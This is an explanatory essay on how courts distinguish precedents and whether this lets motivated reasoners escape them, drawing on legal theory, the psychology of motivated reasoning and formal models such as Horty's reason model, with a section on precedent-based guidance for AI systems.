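# Distinguishing precedents as a loophole for motivated reasoning

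## What it means to distinguish a precedent

A precedent is an earlier decision that a later decision-maker must either follow or show to be different from the case at hand. Precedents matter most in common-law systems such as those of England and the United States, where judges' decisions make up much of the law of contracts, trusts and civil wrongs. A judge distinguishes a precedent when she declines to follow it because the new case has a relevant feature that the earlier case lacked. This freedom lets the law respond to circumstances that the earlier court did not face. But any two cases differ somehow, so a judge who dislikes the outcome a precedent requires might search for a difference that lets her reach the one she wanted. Legal theorists have argued about this worry for decades. Psychologists have studied the kind of reasoning it would involve, and computer scientists have built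 formal models of precedent, partly because some of them now propose to guide AI systems by past decisions.

### A bedtime ruling

The philosopher John Horty explains distinguishing with the example of two parents, Jo and Jack, who have agreed to respect each other's decisions about their two children. One night Emma, who is nine, asks Jo whether she can stay up and watch TV. Emma has done her chores and homework but did not finish her dinner. Jo agrees, giving as her reason that Emma is now nine. The next day Max, who is twelve, asks Jack the same thing. Max has also done his chores and not finished his dinner, but he hasn't finished his homework either. Jack refuses because of the homework.

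Max has a fair complaint. The ratio of a precedent is the ground on which the earlier court rested its decision, and Jo's ground was that a child of nine or more can stay up. Max is twelve, so following the precedent would mean letting him watch TV. Jack instead distinguishes it by pointing out that Emma had done her homework and Max has not. He does not suggest that Jo was wrong about Emma, and her decision stands. If he had declared that nine-year-olds should never have been allowed to stay up and that Jo's ruling no longer counted, he would have been overruling it, which means openly cancelling it. Only some courts may overrule a precedent.

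The parents' agreement turns Jo's decision into a precedent. People ordinarily feel free to reconsider their own past choices, but courts in common-law countries are less free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that they must respect a binding decision even if they think the earlier court got the law wrong. Some courts can overrule a precedent, but a lower court cannot overrule a higher one. England's Court of Appeal, for example, could not overrule the House of Lords, for many years the country's highest court, but it could distinguish a House of Lords decision even when the new case fell within the ratio. A later court must therefore follow a binding precedent or distinguish it. Distinguishing is the main lawful way for a lower court to avoid a precedent that it dislikes and that squarely covers its case, which is why people worry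 about bias in this practice in particular.

Many distinctions are legitimate. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a trustee wrongly gives away property that he holds for someone else, and a court orders the recipient, who paid nothing, to return it. In a later case the recipient has also paid nothing, but she has relied on the gift by using the property as security for a loan. The later court may let her keep the property, because her reliance gives her a claim that the first recipient did not have. A court with no preference between the parties could well draw the same distinction.

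Distinguishing also has limits. Jack could not have cited Max's unfinished dinner, because Emma had not finished hers either and Jo still let her stay up. Treating the dinner as decisive now would imply that Jo had decided wrongly. Legal theorists have turned such limits into conditions on how a later court may narrow an earlier rule. The ratio can also be uncertain, because judges seldom state it as a formula. In a well-known case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. The ratio might cover only drinks, or anything people consume, or any article for human use. Because of this uncertainty, a court can also avoid a precedent by rereading its ratio, a separate move called restrictive reinterpretation.

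### Factors and the case base

Researchers who build formal models of precedent describe each case by its factors, the legally or morally relevant facts that each favour one side of a dispute. In the household, being nine or older, having done the chores and having done the homework all favour the child who wants to stay up. Unfinished dinner and unfinished homework favour sending the child to bed. Emma therefore had three factors on her side and one against, while Max has two on his side and two against. Legal disputes can be described in the same way. In the trade-secrets style example in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), competitors' ability to reverse-engineer a product favours the defendant.

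The case base is the set of past decisions that bind the reasoner. When Max makes his request, it holds one case, Emma's. After Jack's refusal it holds two, and Jo must now respect Jack's decision about homework just as he had to respect hers about age. Distinguishing therefore releases a reasoner from one precedent but adds another, which will bind later decisions, including those of the person who drew the distinction.

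Most differences between the two children's requests are not factors, because they have no bearing on bedtime. Emma is a girl and Max is a boy, and she asked Jo while he asked Jack on a different day. Max is also three years older, which may well be relevant, but it helps his case. The homework is the only relevant difference that supports Jack's answer.

### Motivated reasoning and lying

Suppose Jack wanted a quiet evening and already hoped to send Max to bed when he learned about the homework. He might be lying when he gives the homework as his reason, because he does not think it matters and mentions it only to satisfy Max and Jo. But he might also have gone over Max's day looking for a reason to refuse, found the homework, and come to believe it is important. If he had wanted Max's company, he might have remembered the chores, thought of Jo's ruling and given the homework little weight.

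The believing Jack is engaged in motivated reasoning, in which a wish for a particular conclusion steers how a person searches for grounds and weighs them. The psychologist Ziva Kunda set out the standard account in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of the experimental literature. According to Kunda, people who want a certain conclusion search their memory for beliefs and rules that would support it, and sometimes combine what they know into new beliefs that would. They do not notice that the wish is directing the search, that they are drawing on only part of what they know, or that they might be able to justify the opposite conclusion on another occasion. So they keep what she calls, borrowing the phrase from earlier researchers, an "illusion of objectivity".

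This makes the problem harder to deal with than dishonesty. A rule that judges must give their real reasons could in principle catch the lying Jack, but the believing Jack already complies with it. Looking at the distinction itself doesn't help much either, since an impartial parent could have refused Max on the same ground. To tell whether the wish influenced the judgment, one would have to hold the two cases fixed, change which outcome the reasoner prefers, and see whether the judgment about the difference also changes.

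Kunda also describes a limit on motivated reasoning. People try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and if they cannot, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. She reviews experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgments to others thought more carefully and showed less of several common biases. Courts have to publish reasons for their decisions, but the participants in those experiments had no stake in the answer, so the results do not show that a duty to give reasons would restrain someone who does.

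### Three claims behind the loophole

The complaint that distinguishing is a loophole combines three claims, which need different kinds of support:

- Some difference between the new case and the precedent always exists.
- Some admissible difference always exists, that is, one which the rules of the practice accept as a ground for distinguishing.
- A biased reasoner will find an admissible difference and use it to reach the outcome it prefers.

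Nobody in the debate denies that any two cases differ in some way, if only in when or where they happened. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, takes a stronger point from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that any case is like, and unlike, any other in infinitely many ways. But little follows from this alone, because not every difference is a reason to set a precedent aside. If Jack had told Max that Emma's ruling did not apply because it was now a different day, Max would have known that Jack had not distinguished the ruling.

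Whether an admissible difference always exists depends on what makes a difference admissible, and theorists disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with the trust case. A later court might think that the recipient should never have had to return the property. If it may distinguish the precedent just because the first case concerned personal property and the new one concerns land, precedents barely constrain courts. If it must also show that land raises some special consideration in this setting, precedents constrain courts much more, but someone then has to judge what counts as special.

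Even if the difference must be a recognised factor, courts may still have a lot of room to distinguish precedents. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) considers a model with 26 factors, each of which a case may have or lack, giving about 67 million possible combinations. The paper argues that if a precedent binds only cases at least as strong for the side that won before, it is "all too easy" to find a factor that sets the new case apart. Considering the grounds on which the earlier court relied helps only partly. The paper proposes comparing cases one legal issue at a time. An issue with two factors allows only four combinations, and the paper estimates that fewer than 150 precedents would settle every issue in the model.

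So the claim is false if "always" is taken strictly, at least where the list of factors is fixed. If Emma came back a week later with her chores and homework done and her dinner again unfinished, no factor would distinguish the new request from the old one, and Jo's ruling would bind Jack. People still dispute how often such cases arise, and whether a reasoner who faces one may add to the list of factors. Published judgments are a poor guide to how often they arise because, as Spellman and Schauer (2012) point out in *Legal Reasoning*, people rarely litigate, and even more rarely appeal, when a past decision plainly settles their dispute. Appeal courts therefore see a disproportionate number of cases in which the precedents leave room for argument.

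An analysis of precedent cannot establish that a biased reasoner will find and use such a difference, because that is a claim about behaviour. A court might have many admissible distinctions available and still draw only those it would have drawn without any preference about the outcome. The Legal Realists, a line of writers and practitioners going back to the 1930s, doubted that courts behave this way. They thought judges often settle on an outcome for non-legal reasons, such as sympathy with one party, and then find rules and precedents to support it. The legal profession has traditionally held that training protects judges from this kind of reasoning. Spellman and Schauer find the Realist picture consistent with the psychology of motivated reasoning, but they treat whether training protects judges as an open empirical question.

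Spellman and Schauer's discussion of *Miranda v. Arizona* shows where a judge's preference is most likely to affect a ruling. In that 1966 decision, the US Supreme Court required police to warn suspects in custody of their rights before questioning them. A lower-court judge who thinks the decision was a mistake must still apply it when officers plainly gave no warning to a suspect in a cell, and Spellman and Schauer report that judges largely do respect clear rulings from higher courts. When it is uncertain whether the suspect was in custody, the judge's opinion of *Miranda* will probably affect her answer. Spellman and Schauer also report that the Supreme Court's own past decisions seem to explain little about how its members vote. This is weaker evidence about distinguishing than it may appear, because the Supreme Court can overrule its precedents and so has less need to distinguish them.

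The two disputed claims are connected. If Kunda is right that people reach the conclusion they want only when they can justify it to a dispassionate observer, then the rules about which differences count help restrain bias. An observer who accepts any factual difference will restrain almost nobody, but one who demands a difference that matters will stop some biased reasoners, including sincere ones, because they will look for a justification and fail to find it.

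### Machines that decide by precedent

The reasoner need not be a judge, or even a person. At a 2023 seminar, Ilaria Canavotto presented joint work with Horty and Eric Pacuit that models machine ethics on common-law precedent (Ciabattoni, Horty et al., 2023, *Normative Reasoning for AI*). She discussed applying it to a robot childminder, which would be in much the same position as Jack. Interest has since spread to language models. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) surveys ways of using law to make AI systems safer, including proposals to build repositories of past decisions that would guide a system in new situations.

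Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, built a system that uses precedents to make decisions such as whether to remove a comment from an online community. The system retrieves past cases that resemble the new one, and a language model labels each "Precedent" or "Doesn't Apply". Chen and Zhang note that lawyers would call a case with the second label distinguished. The cases labelled as precedents determine the decision. For four of the five user groups tested, this procedure matched the group's own judgments significantly better than written guidelines did, with gains of roughly 21 to 33 percentage points when a language model made the decisions. The improvement was significant only when the selected precedents were binding.

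These results support the use of precedents, but they do not test the loophole, since the experiment gave the model no reason to prefer one outcome over another. A preference could still affect the decision through the label "Doesn't Apply", which removes a past case from consideration. To save labour, Chen and Zhang ask only whether a case applies and do not require an argument for the answer, whereas Jack had to at least mention the homework.

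Caputo identifies a related gap in a project that uses example cases to align AI models with human values. Legal experts in that project name the features that affect their judgment of a case, such as a user's age, and a language model then writes variants of the case that change those features. The method offers no way to identify which other differences should count. A system that learned from these cases would still encounter new ones that differ in ways the experts never considered, and Caputo concludes that nobody could fully predict how it would judge them.

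The loophole exists whether or not a machine can wish for an outcome as Jack does. An instruction, a habit acquired in training, or anything else besides the precedents is enough if it pushes the system towards one outcome and affects which differences it treats as important. The differences between cases, and the rules that make some of them admissible, are the same for a machine as for a court. Kunda's findings concern people, so separate evidence is needed on how a machine behaves when it leans towards an outcome.

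## Rules that courts may narrow and rules they may not

Jo's rule had let children of nine or more stay up and watch TV. When Jack refused Max because of the homework, he also changed the rule by adding an exception for children who had not finished their homework. Legal theorists disagree about whether someone who may add such exceptions is following a rule at all.

Both sides of this disagreement think that a precedent binds through a general rule, which the earlier court laid down as its ratio. Both also accept that a court must sometimes reach a result it thinks is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this by saying that precedents have practical, and not merely theoretical, authority. A binding decision keeps its force even after somebody shows that it was mistaken, unlike an expert's opinion, which has theoretical authority because it is evidence about the right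 answer.

### Simpson's paradox

In 1961, the English legal scholar A. W. B. Simpson called it a paradox that lawyers think of courts as working under rules even though the rules change from one case to the next. Rules are meant to keep decisions consistent, and rules that keep changing seem unable to do that. The American scholar Edward Levi had made a similar observation in 1949, writing that the rules of the common law "are remade with each case".

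In the household example, suppose Jack may add an exception whenever Jo's rule gives a result he dislikes. He will then apply the rule only when he already agrees with the result, so Jo's ruling never changes what he does. This is true whether he dislikes the result for good reasons or because he wants a quiet evening.

Two views would limit this loophole. Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin's *Judges as Rulemakers* (2004) defends a strict rule view, on which a court must apply the rule as it stands unless it has the authority to overrule it. Joseph Raz's *The Authority of Law* (1979) builds on Simpson's work to argue that courts may change the rules they inherit, but only in certain ways.

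### The case for applying rules as they stand

Alexander and Sherwin start from the fact that judges make mistakes. They argue that if judges reasoned flawlessly, courts should give earlier decisions only the weight they naturally carry in moral reasoning. A flawless judge would consider, for example, whether people had made plans around a decision. But a real judge who thinks a rule gives the wrong result may be mistaken. If all judges follow their own view whenever they disagree with a rule, they will sometimes improve on it and sometimes do worse. Alexander and Sherwin think courts will make fewer errors overall if they treat the rules in past decisions as authoritative.

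Their argument is about error in general, but motivated reasoning makes it stronger. A judge who wants one side to win is more likely to be mistaken when she concludes that the rule gives the wrong result, and if Kunda is right, she will feel as objective as usual. Departing from the rule only when she is sure will therefore not protect her from this error.

On the strict rule view, a judge who follows a rule doesn't weigh it against the merits of the case. Rigoni (2014), in *Legal Rules, Legal Reasoning, and Nonmonotonic Logic*, rejects this view but illustrates the point with a shopper who has $400 to spend on a suit. If he is choosing between a $200 suit and a $300 suit, the price counts in favour of the cheaper one, but better cloth or a better fit may outweigh it. A $500 suit is out of the question, however good it is. For Alexander and Sherwin, a precedent is like the $400 limit. A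 judge who follows one may still think, after deciding against a party, that the party had the better case.

Rigoni reports the strict theorists' argument against letting judges follow a rule only when the benefits of keeping it, such as predictability, outweigh the harm it would do in the case before them. Suppose every judge reasons this way, and all of them know it. Each then expects the others to abandon the rule whenever the harm seems large enough to them. Nobody can rely on the rule as much as before, so there is less benefit in keeping it, and judges depart from it more readily. Because they all expect this, reliance falls further, and the benefit of keeping the rule falls towards zero.

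Rigoni does not assess this argument, and it seems to depend on how much the judges disagree. If Jo and Jack nearly agree on when a child should go to bed, Emma and Max can predict their decisions quite well even though both parents reserve the right to depart from a ruling. The process goes further when the decision-makers disagree a lot, or when some have preferences the others cannot foresee.

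The strict rule view also implies that distinguishing is a form of overruling. Rigoni illustrates this with a dispute in which Betty complains that Abel's adult bookshop is a nuisance. An earlier court held that adult bookshops are a nuisance in neighbourhoods with residential zoning. Abel's neighbourhood has that zoning, but the authorities have granted so many exemptions that 90 percent of its buildings are now commercial. A judge could distinguish the precedent by holding that an adult bookshop is not a nuisance in a residential zone where most buildings are commercial, or overrule it by holding that adult bookshops in residential zones are never a nuisance. Either way, the judge declines to apply a rule that covers the dispute and makes a new one. The only difference is that distinguishing cancels the old rule for some neighbourhoods, while overruling cancels it for all of them. In a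 passage that Rigoni quotes, Alexander and Sherwin accept that their model "does not and cannot distinguish between overruling precedent and modifying" it.

Distinguishing then amounts to partial overruling, which is enough for a biased judge. If she can cancel the rule in just those disputes where she dislikes the result, she controls the outcome of the case before her as much as a court that can cancel the rule altogether. In *Precedential Constraint, its Scope and Strength*, Alexander (2011) compares three models of precedent and concludes that only one is both constraining and coherent.

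The strict rule view would address the loophole without requiring anyone to find out why a judge wanted to depart from a precedent. Max would only need to show that he is twelve. Jack's point about the homework might be sincere and even good, but it would not justify departing from Jo's rule.

### What the remedy costs

The drawback of the strict rule view is that courts will apply bad rules, and will apply good ones to cases that nobody had in mind when the rule was made. Aristotle noticed the same problem with general laws. Lawmakers have to speak in universal terms, so they provide for the usual case, knowing that unusual ones will arise. He thought a judge facing an unusual case should correct the law by supplying what the lawmaker would have said about it. The strict rule view forbids any court that cannot overrule from doing this. If Max had a fever and asked to stay up, Jack would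 have to let him, because Jo's rule mentions only age. The woman who borrowed against a gift of trust property, not knowing that it belonged to somebody else, would have to give it back because an earlier recipient had to. A trial judge would have to find Abel's shop a nuisance even in a street full of shops, and Abel would have to seek a higher court that could change the rule.

Alexander and Sherwin acknowledge this, and describe their model's apparent resistance to change as its main drawback. They propose refinements to soften it, including conditions a rule must meet before it has authority and an account of when courts should overrule. But overruling doesn't help much with the worry about bias. Alexander later concluded that no algorithm can settle when a court should overrule a precedent. A high court with a preferred outcome would therefore keep a good deal of freedom, although it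 would have to cancel the old rule openly instead of claiming to respect it.

Whether a strict system is worth its bad results depends on how often courts are right when they depart from a rule. If most exceptions resemble the fever, the system will produce many bad results to prevent a few biased ones, but it may do better if most resemble Jack's wish for a quiet evening. Alexander and Sherwin's claim that rules reduce error depends on these proportions, and argument alone probably cannot establish it.

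Rigoni instead objects that the strict rule view ignores a central practice of common-law courts. Judges and lawyers treat distinguishing and overruling as different, and the court system depends on the difference. Federal trial courts in the United States, for example, may distinguish precedents but not overrule them. If distinguishing were a kind of overruling, Rigoni argues, precedent would constrain trial courts no more than it constrains the highest appellate courts. He thinks a theory of judicial reasoning should explain what judges do, so one that can account for distinguishing has an advantage, though he calls the advantage slight if distinguishing is not essential to judicial reasoning.

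This is a good objection to the strict rule view as a description of the common law, but a weaker one to the view as a recommendation. Someone who thinks that distinguishing gives judges too much freedom could accept that judges do it all the time and reply that trial courts should stop. Alexander and Sherwin's argument is about which approach to precedent is best, so at least part of it survives the objection. But they would then be proposing a reform, and would have to defend what happens to Abel.

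Rigoni also questions whether strict rules would do much to restrain a biased judge. He is responding to Frederick Schauer, another defender of rules, who argued in 2008 that people who reason by comparing cases are never forced to a conclusion they had rejected. Suppose a president is convinced that he should not invade Iraq. On Schauer's account, a comparison with Germany in the 1930s will not change his mind, because he will pick out similarities and differences that support the view he already holds. If that is right, a judge who wants to avoid a precedent will always come to see it as different from the case at hand.

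Rigoni replies that nobody has shown this bias to be unavoidable, and that the same problem would arise for rules. A judge has to work out what rule the earlier court laid down and whether its words cover the new facts. If the rule is that "bookstores are not nuisances", she must decide whether "bookstores" includes Abel's. If her preference affects how she compares cases, Rigoni sees no reason why it wouldn't also affect how she reads a rule. Rigoni also doubts that a rule is safer because it has one correct meaning, while there are many acceptable ways to compare two cases. Suppose a manager who is biased against women must promote either a man or a more capable woman. Adding a second woman, as capable as the first, would give the manager two correct choices, but it would not make the manager any more or less likely to promote the man.

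He does concede that bias is harder when the evidence is obvious. This seems more important than he makes it, because some rules depend on facts that are easy to check. No judge could sincerely believe for long that Max is eight. A rule about "residential neighbourhoods" leaves more room for bias, and one about "reasonable care" leaves a great deal. A ban on new exceptions would therefore restrain biased judges where a rule's terms are clear. Where they are vague, a judge barred from adding an exception may be able to get the same result by reading the rule not to apply.

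### The Raz/Simpson conditions

Raz and Simpson give a less drastic answer to the paradox. A later court may change an earlier rule, but the change must satisfy two conditions:

- *Narrowing.* The change may only add restrictions to the old rule.
- *Past outcomes.* The changed rule must still yield the original outcome in the case that introduced it, and in any later case that relied on it.

Jack's change satisfies both conditions. His rule that children aged nine or older can stay up unless they have not finished their homework only adds a restriction to Jo's rule. It also still lets Emma stay up, since she had finished her homework.

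Horty gives two examples of changes that would fail. If Jack had replaced Jo's rule with "female children can stay up and watch TV", the new rule would stop Max and still allow Emma, but it would violate the narrowing condition because it also covers a seven-year-old girl to whom Jo's rule did not apply. If he had written "children of nine or more who have finished their dinner can stay up and watch TV", the new rule would narrow Jo's and stop Max, who left his dinner. But Emma left hers too, so the new rule would no longer let her stay up, which violates the condition on past outcomes.

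The conditions restore the difference between distinguishing and overruling that the strict rule view gives up. A court that distinguishes leaves a rule under which every past decision still comes out as it did, while a court that overrules may adopt a rule under which some of those decisions were wrong. A legal system can therefore let its trial courts distinguish precedents but not overrule them, as common-law systems do.

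The condition on past outcomes also becomes more demanding as decisions accumulate. Suppose that, before Max made his request, Emma had asked again on a night when her homework was unfinished, and Jo had let her stay up for the same reason as before. Jack could not then have added his exception for homework, because it would have changed the outcome of a case that relied on the rule. Each time a court applies a rule despite some fact, later courts have a harder time making an exception for that fact alone. On this account, later courts have a lot of freedom to narrow a new rule, but should have much less once courts have applied it to many different situations.

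### Exceptions that pass both conditions

That conclusion holds only if there is some limit on what an exception may mention, and neither condition sets one. Jack could have ruled that children aged nine or older can stay up unless the child's name is Max. This ruling meets both conditions because it adds a restriction to Jo's rule and still lets Emma watch TV. But no one would accept a child's name as a reason for sending him to bed.

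Exceptions of this kind also let Jack get around the failures in Horty's two examples. The table lists six rules that would each send Max to bed.

| Children can stay up if they are ... | Only narrows Jo's rule? | Still lets Emma stay up? |
|---|---|---|
| nine or more, with their homework finished | Yes | Yes |
| female | No | Yes |
| nine or more, with their dinner finished | Yes | No |
| nine or more, and not named Max | Yes | Yes |
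| nine or more, and female | Yes | Yes |
| nine or more, and have either finished their dinner or are named Emma | Yes | Yes |

Jack could not replace Jo's rule with one for all girls, but he can limit it to girls of nine or more. If a seven-year-old girl later asks to stay up, no ruling covers her, and he can let her. After these two decisions, the household in effect has the rule for all girls that the narrowing condition seemed to exclude. Jack also could not require every child to finish dinner, because Emma had not finished hers. But he can name her as an exception, which preserves her outcome and applies the requirement to every other child.

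The method works for any rule and any number of past cases. Suppose parents have followed Jo's rule a hundred times, and Jack wants to avoid it in the next case. That case will have some feature that none of the others had, even if it is only the date. An exception for that feature narrows the rule and leaves all hundred outcomes as they were. So if courts can base exceptions on any feature, the two conditions never require a court to decide a new case in a particular way. The narrowing condition stops Jack from widening a rule in one step, and the condition on past outcomes stops him from rejecting what Jo did for Emma, but neither helps Max, who is appealing to the precedent.

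Alexander and Sherwin use this point to argue against Raz that the limits on distinguishing are illusory, because a judge whose preferred rule fails the conditions can always formulate an equivalent one that meets them. Rigoni, who discusses their argument in *Common-Law Judicial Reasoning and Analogy* (2014), leaves open whether it defeats Raz's attempt to treat distinguishing as a special, limited kind of overruling. But he agrees that requiring the new rule to justify the old result is not enough, since a judge can write whatever rule she likes and add an exception for the earlier case.

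The conditions work much better if exceptions may refer only to recognised factors. Jack then cannot base an exception on names, dates or the sex of the child, only on the homework. If Max had finished that as well, Jack would have had to let him stay up. Horty has proved that when cases are described in this way, the Raz/Simpson conditions permit exactly the same decisions as the reason model, which requires a new decision to be consistent with the priority ordering of past cases. The proof takes the list of factors as given, so it does not establish which facts belong on the list.

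Rigoni thinks judicial practice already contains such a limit. He rejects the premise that a judge with the power to distinguish may use any factual difference to do so. Courts rarely if ever distinguish a case because of the plaintiff's first name or the day of the week he sued. In his view, a judge who set a precedent aside because the new plaintiff was named "Tom" and not "John" would be no more engaged in judicial reasoning than a judge who had taken a bribe.

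This seems right about names, but it is less reassuring about bias, because a biased judge has little reason to use a name. Jack could say that Max had already watched TV in the afternoon, that he has a football match in the morning, or that he was rude at dinner. Each of these could matter to bedtime, and an exception based on it would pass both conditions as long as it did not apply to Emma. Exceptions for names show that the conditions are incomplete, but plausible exceptions are more dangerous in practice because both the judge and other people can accept them.

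### Whether the court must think the new rule better

Raz adds that even when the two conditions allow a court to narrow a rule, it should do so only if it thinks the narrower rule is better than the old one. This requirement might restrain a biased court, but how much depends on what the court is biased about.

Suppose first that Jack has no objection to Jo's rule and just wants a quiet evening. He cannot honestly think the household would be better off with a rule that singles out children named Max, so the requirement excludes that exception. But he might honestly think that children should finish their homework before they watch TV. Even if he believes this only because he wants Max in bed, he satisfies the requirement, because he thinks the new rule is better. He violates it if he offers the homework rule as a pretext without believing in it, but nobody else can easily tell. Raz's addition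 therefore rules out the sillier exceptions for a court that is honest with itself, and leaves the plausible ones to the court's judgment, which motivated reasoning would affect.

The requirement restrains a decision-maker even less when he dislikes the rule itself. Suppose Jack thinks no child should stay up on a school night. Every exception to Jo's rule keeps some child in bed, so he thinks every exception improves the results, even one for children named Max. He may feel that singling out one child by name is unfair, but then he can choose a more respectable exception that stops more children from staying up. If he must make the best change that the conditions allow, he should restrict the rule to a nine-year-old in exactly Emma's circumstances, which is close to what the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called confining a case to its facts. A requirement meant to restrain Jack would then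 oblige him to leave as little of Jo's rule as possible.

Alexander and Sherwin make a similar argument about reasons. Suppose a court may distinguish a precedent only if a new fact is a strong enough reason to change the result. In a passage that Rigoni quotes, they say that if a judge thinks the earlier court reasoned wrongly, the reason supplied by the new fact "will always be 'stronger'" from her point of view than the reason for the earlier outcome. For example, if Jack thinks that an unfinished dinner should have been enough to send Emma to bed, he thinks the reasons were against her staying up even without the homework. Requiring the homework to be important enough to change the result therefore doesn't constrain him, because any further reason against staying up, however slight, will seem enough.

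Rigoni answers that a fact about a case does not automatically count as a reason for deciding it. If a female plaintiff won a case she should have lost, the next defendant cannot therefore cite being a man as a reason to rule for him, and people would suspect a judge who gave that reason of hiding her real one. This answer covers irrelevant facts, but a judge who rejects the precedent needs only one relevant fact on her side, even a minor one.

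Rigoni's other answer is that a judge must identify the reasons on each side before she can weigh them and decide which way a case should go, so her preferred result comes too late to affect what she counts as a reason. He admits that this works only if she does not revise her list afterwards. If she can, her judgment may lead her to regard almost any new fact as a reason, and then she can always find a distinction. Rigoni grants that people sometimes do this, but replies that they also reread rules to suit the decision they want, and that defenders of strict rules would have to show that revising reasons is more likely than misreading rules. That is a fair reply in an argument about which theory is better, but it doesn't show whether either kind of precedent would restrain a biased judge. Rigoni himself says that his discussion of judges' states of mind rests on very little empirical evidence.

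It may be better to forbid a judge who rejects the precedent to use that opinion. Lamond (2005), in *Do precedents create rules?*, argues that later courts must decide cases on the basis that the earlier decision was correct. Jack would then have to put aside his views about school nights, accept that Emma, at nine and with her dinner unfinished, was rightly allowed to stay up, and then ask whether unfinished homework still makes enough of a difference. He could still say yes too readily because he wants a quiet evening, but he could no longer count his disagreement with Jo against Max. Lamond finds distinguishing hard to reconcile with the usual accounts of what rules do, and concludes that precedents do not create rules. He therefore does not regard this requirement as a limit on how courts may rewrite rules. On his view, an earlier decision settles how the reasons in that case balanced,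 and gives later courts a special kind of reason to decide the same way.

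## Precedent as a ranking of reasons

In *Do precedents create rules?*, Lamond requires later courts to accept that the earlier decision was correct, but a court could accept this and still not know what follows for its own case. Jack might agree that Jo was right about Emma but think the decision has no bearing on Max. Jo let Emma stay up because she was nine, although her unfinished dinner counted against her. John Horty argues that anyone who treats that decision as correct must also accept that, in this household, being nine or older counts for more than an unfinished dinner.

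Horty (2011), in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, built on this idea a formal model that other researchers now call the reason model. In the book-length version, Horty (2025) describes courts as building a shared priority ordering among reasons. Each decision adds comparisons to the ordering, and later decision-makers may add more but not reverse existing ones. Jo and Jack may end up with a ranking that neither of them would have chosen alone.

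### The parts of the model

In the reason model, a case consists of facts, a reason and an outcome. The facts are all the factors present in the dispute, whichever side they favour. The reason is the factor or group of factors on which the court based its decision, and it serves as the ratio. It can contain only factors that were present and favour the winner. The outcome is a decision for one side or the other.

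Four definitions turn a collection of such cases into a constraint on the next one:

- *Strength.* One reason is at least as strong as another for the same side if it contains every factor in the other.
- *Priority ordering.* A decision ranks the court's reason, and every reason at least as strong, above every reason for the losing side that was present in the case. The ordering for a case base collects the rankings from all its cases.
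- *Consistency.* A case base is consistent if it does not rank any two reasons both ways round.
- *Permissible decision.* If the case base is consistent, a court may decide for a side on a stated reason as long as adding that decision leaves the case base consistent. If no reason for one side passes this test, the court must decide for the other.

Suppose a court based its decision on the reason R, and let L be the set of all factors in the case that favoured the loser. A reason U for the losing side then ranks below a reason V for the winning side exactly when every factor in U is also in L (U ⊆ L) and every factor in R is also in V (R ⊆ V).

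In Emma's case, R is being nine or older and L is the unfinished dinner. Jo's decision therefore ranks being nine or older above an unfinished dinner. It also ranks both being nine or older and having done the chores above an unfinished dinner, because adding a favourable factor cannot weaken the reason.

If Jack sends Max to bed because of the unfinished homework, he ranks it above Max's age and his chores, both separately and together. Emma's case does not rank unfinished homework, so the case base stays consistent. If Jack instead cites the unfinished dinner, he ranks it above being nine or older, but Jo's decision ranks those two reasons the other way round. The model therefore forbids Jack from deciding on that basis, even though the outcome for Max would be the same.

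The model ranks the strength of reasons only through decided cases. It assigns no numbers to factors and does not assume that two factors outweigh one. Until somebody decides a case in which chores and unfinished homework favor opposite outcomes, the household has no ranking between them, and either parent may set one.

### The crocodile and the assistance dog

*Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) illustrates the model with the case of a passenger who complained of discrimination after an airline refused to let him bring his pet crocodile on board. The crocodile was on a leash or in a cage, which favoured the passenger, but it also presented a safety or hygiene risk, which favoured the airline. The court decided for the airline because of the risk, and so ranked the risk above the restraint.

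Another passenger then complains that the airline refused her dog. Like the crocodile, the dog is restrained and presents a safety or hygiene risk, but it is also her assistance animal. Suppose the judge wants the passenger to win. The judge cannot base the decision on the dog's restraint, because the crocodile case ranks risk above restraint. The judge can base it on the dog's being an assistance animal, which the crocodile was not. This decision ranks assistance status above risk, which is consistent with ranking risk above restraint.

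She could also cite the leash and the assistance status together, since that combined reason contains something the crocodile case lacked. She needs at least one factor that favours the passenger and was absent from the precedent. Mullins calls such factors the possible distinguishing factors. If the precedent's reason applies to a new case that has none of them, the court must follow the precedent.

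The US Supreme Court faced such a case in 2020. Four years earlier, it had struck down a Texas law that required doctors who performed abortions to have admitting privileges at a nearby hospital. It now struck down a nearly identical Louisiana law, although most of its members thought the Texas decision had been a mistake. If the two laws raised the same factors, then under the reason model, any court that could not overrule the Texas decision would have had to reach the same result.

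The judge in the dog case may also follow the precedent. If she decides for the airline because of the risk, she ranks risk above restraint and assistance status combined. This extends the crocodile case, because later passengers can no longer avoid it by showing that their animal assists them. Either decision leaves the next court with less freedom than she had.

So the model does constrain a judge who prefers one outcome. She may sincerely believe, because she likes the passenger, that a leash makes any animal safe enough to fly. But the earlier court has already weighed the leash against the risk, and she cannot revise that comparison. To rule for the passenger, she must find a consideration that the earlier court did not weigh.

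### Leaving out the stated reason

Horty contrasts the reason model with the result model, which ignores the earlier court's stated reason. On the result model, a precedent binds only when the new case is at least as strong for the side that won before. The new case meets this condition if it has every factor that favoured that side in the old case and no new factor favouring the other side.

Both models leave the judge free to decide for the passenger with the dog, because assistance status is a new factor on her side. The models differ when the new case lacks something that helped the earlier winner. Suppose Max asks to stay up on another night, when he has done his homework but hasn't done his chores or finished his dinner. He is twelve, so Jo's reason covers him, and the only factor against him is his unfinished dinner, which was also a factor against Emma. The reason model requires Jack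 to let him stay up. On the result model, Jack may refuse because Emma had done her chores and Max has not, even though Jo never relied on the chores.

A biased reasoner therefore has more ways to distinguish a precedent under the result model, which lets them point to an extra factor on the side they prefer or a missing factor on the other side. The reason model allows only the extra factor. How the earlier court states its reason therefore matters a great deal, and a short reason binds more cases than a long one. If Jo had said that Emma could stay up because she was nine and had done both her chores and her homework, her ruling would not have covered Max on either night.

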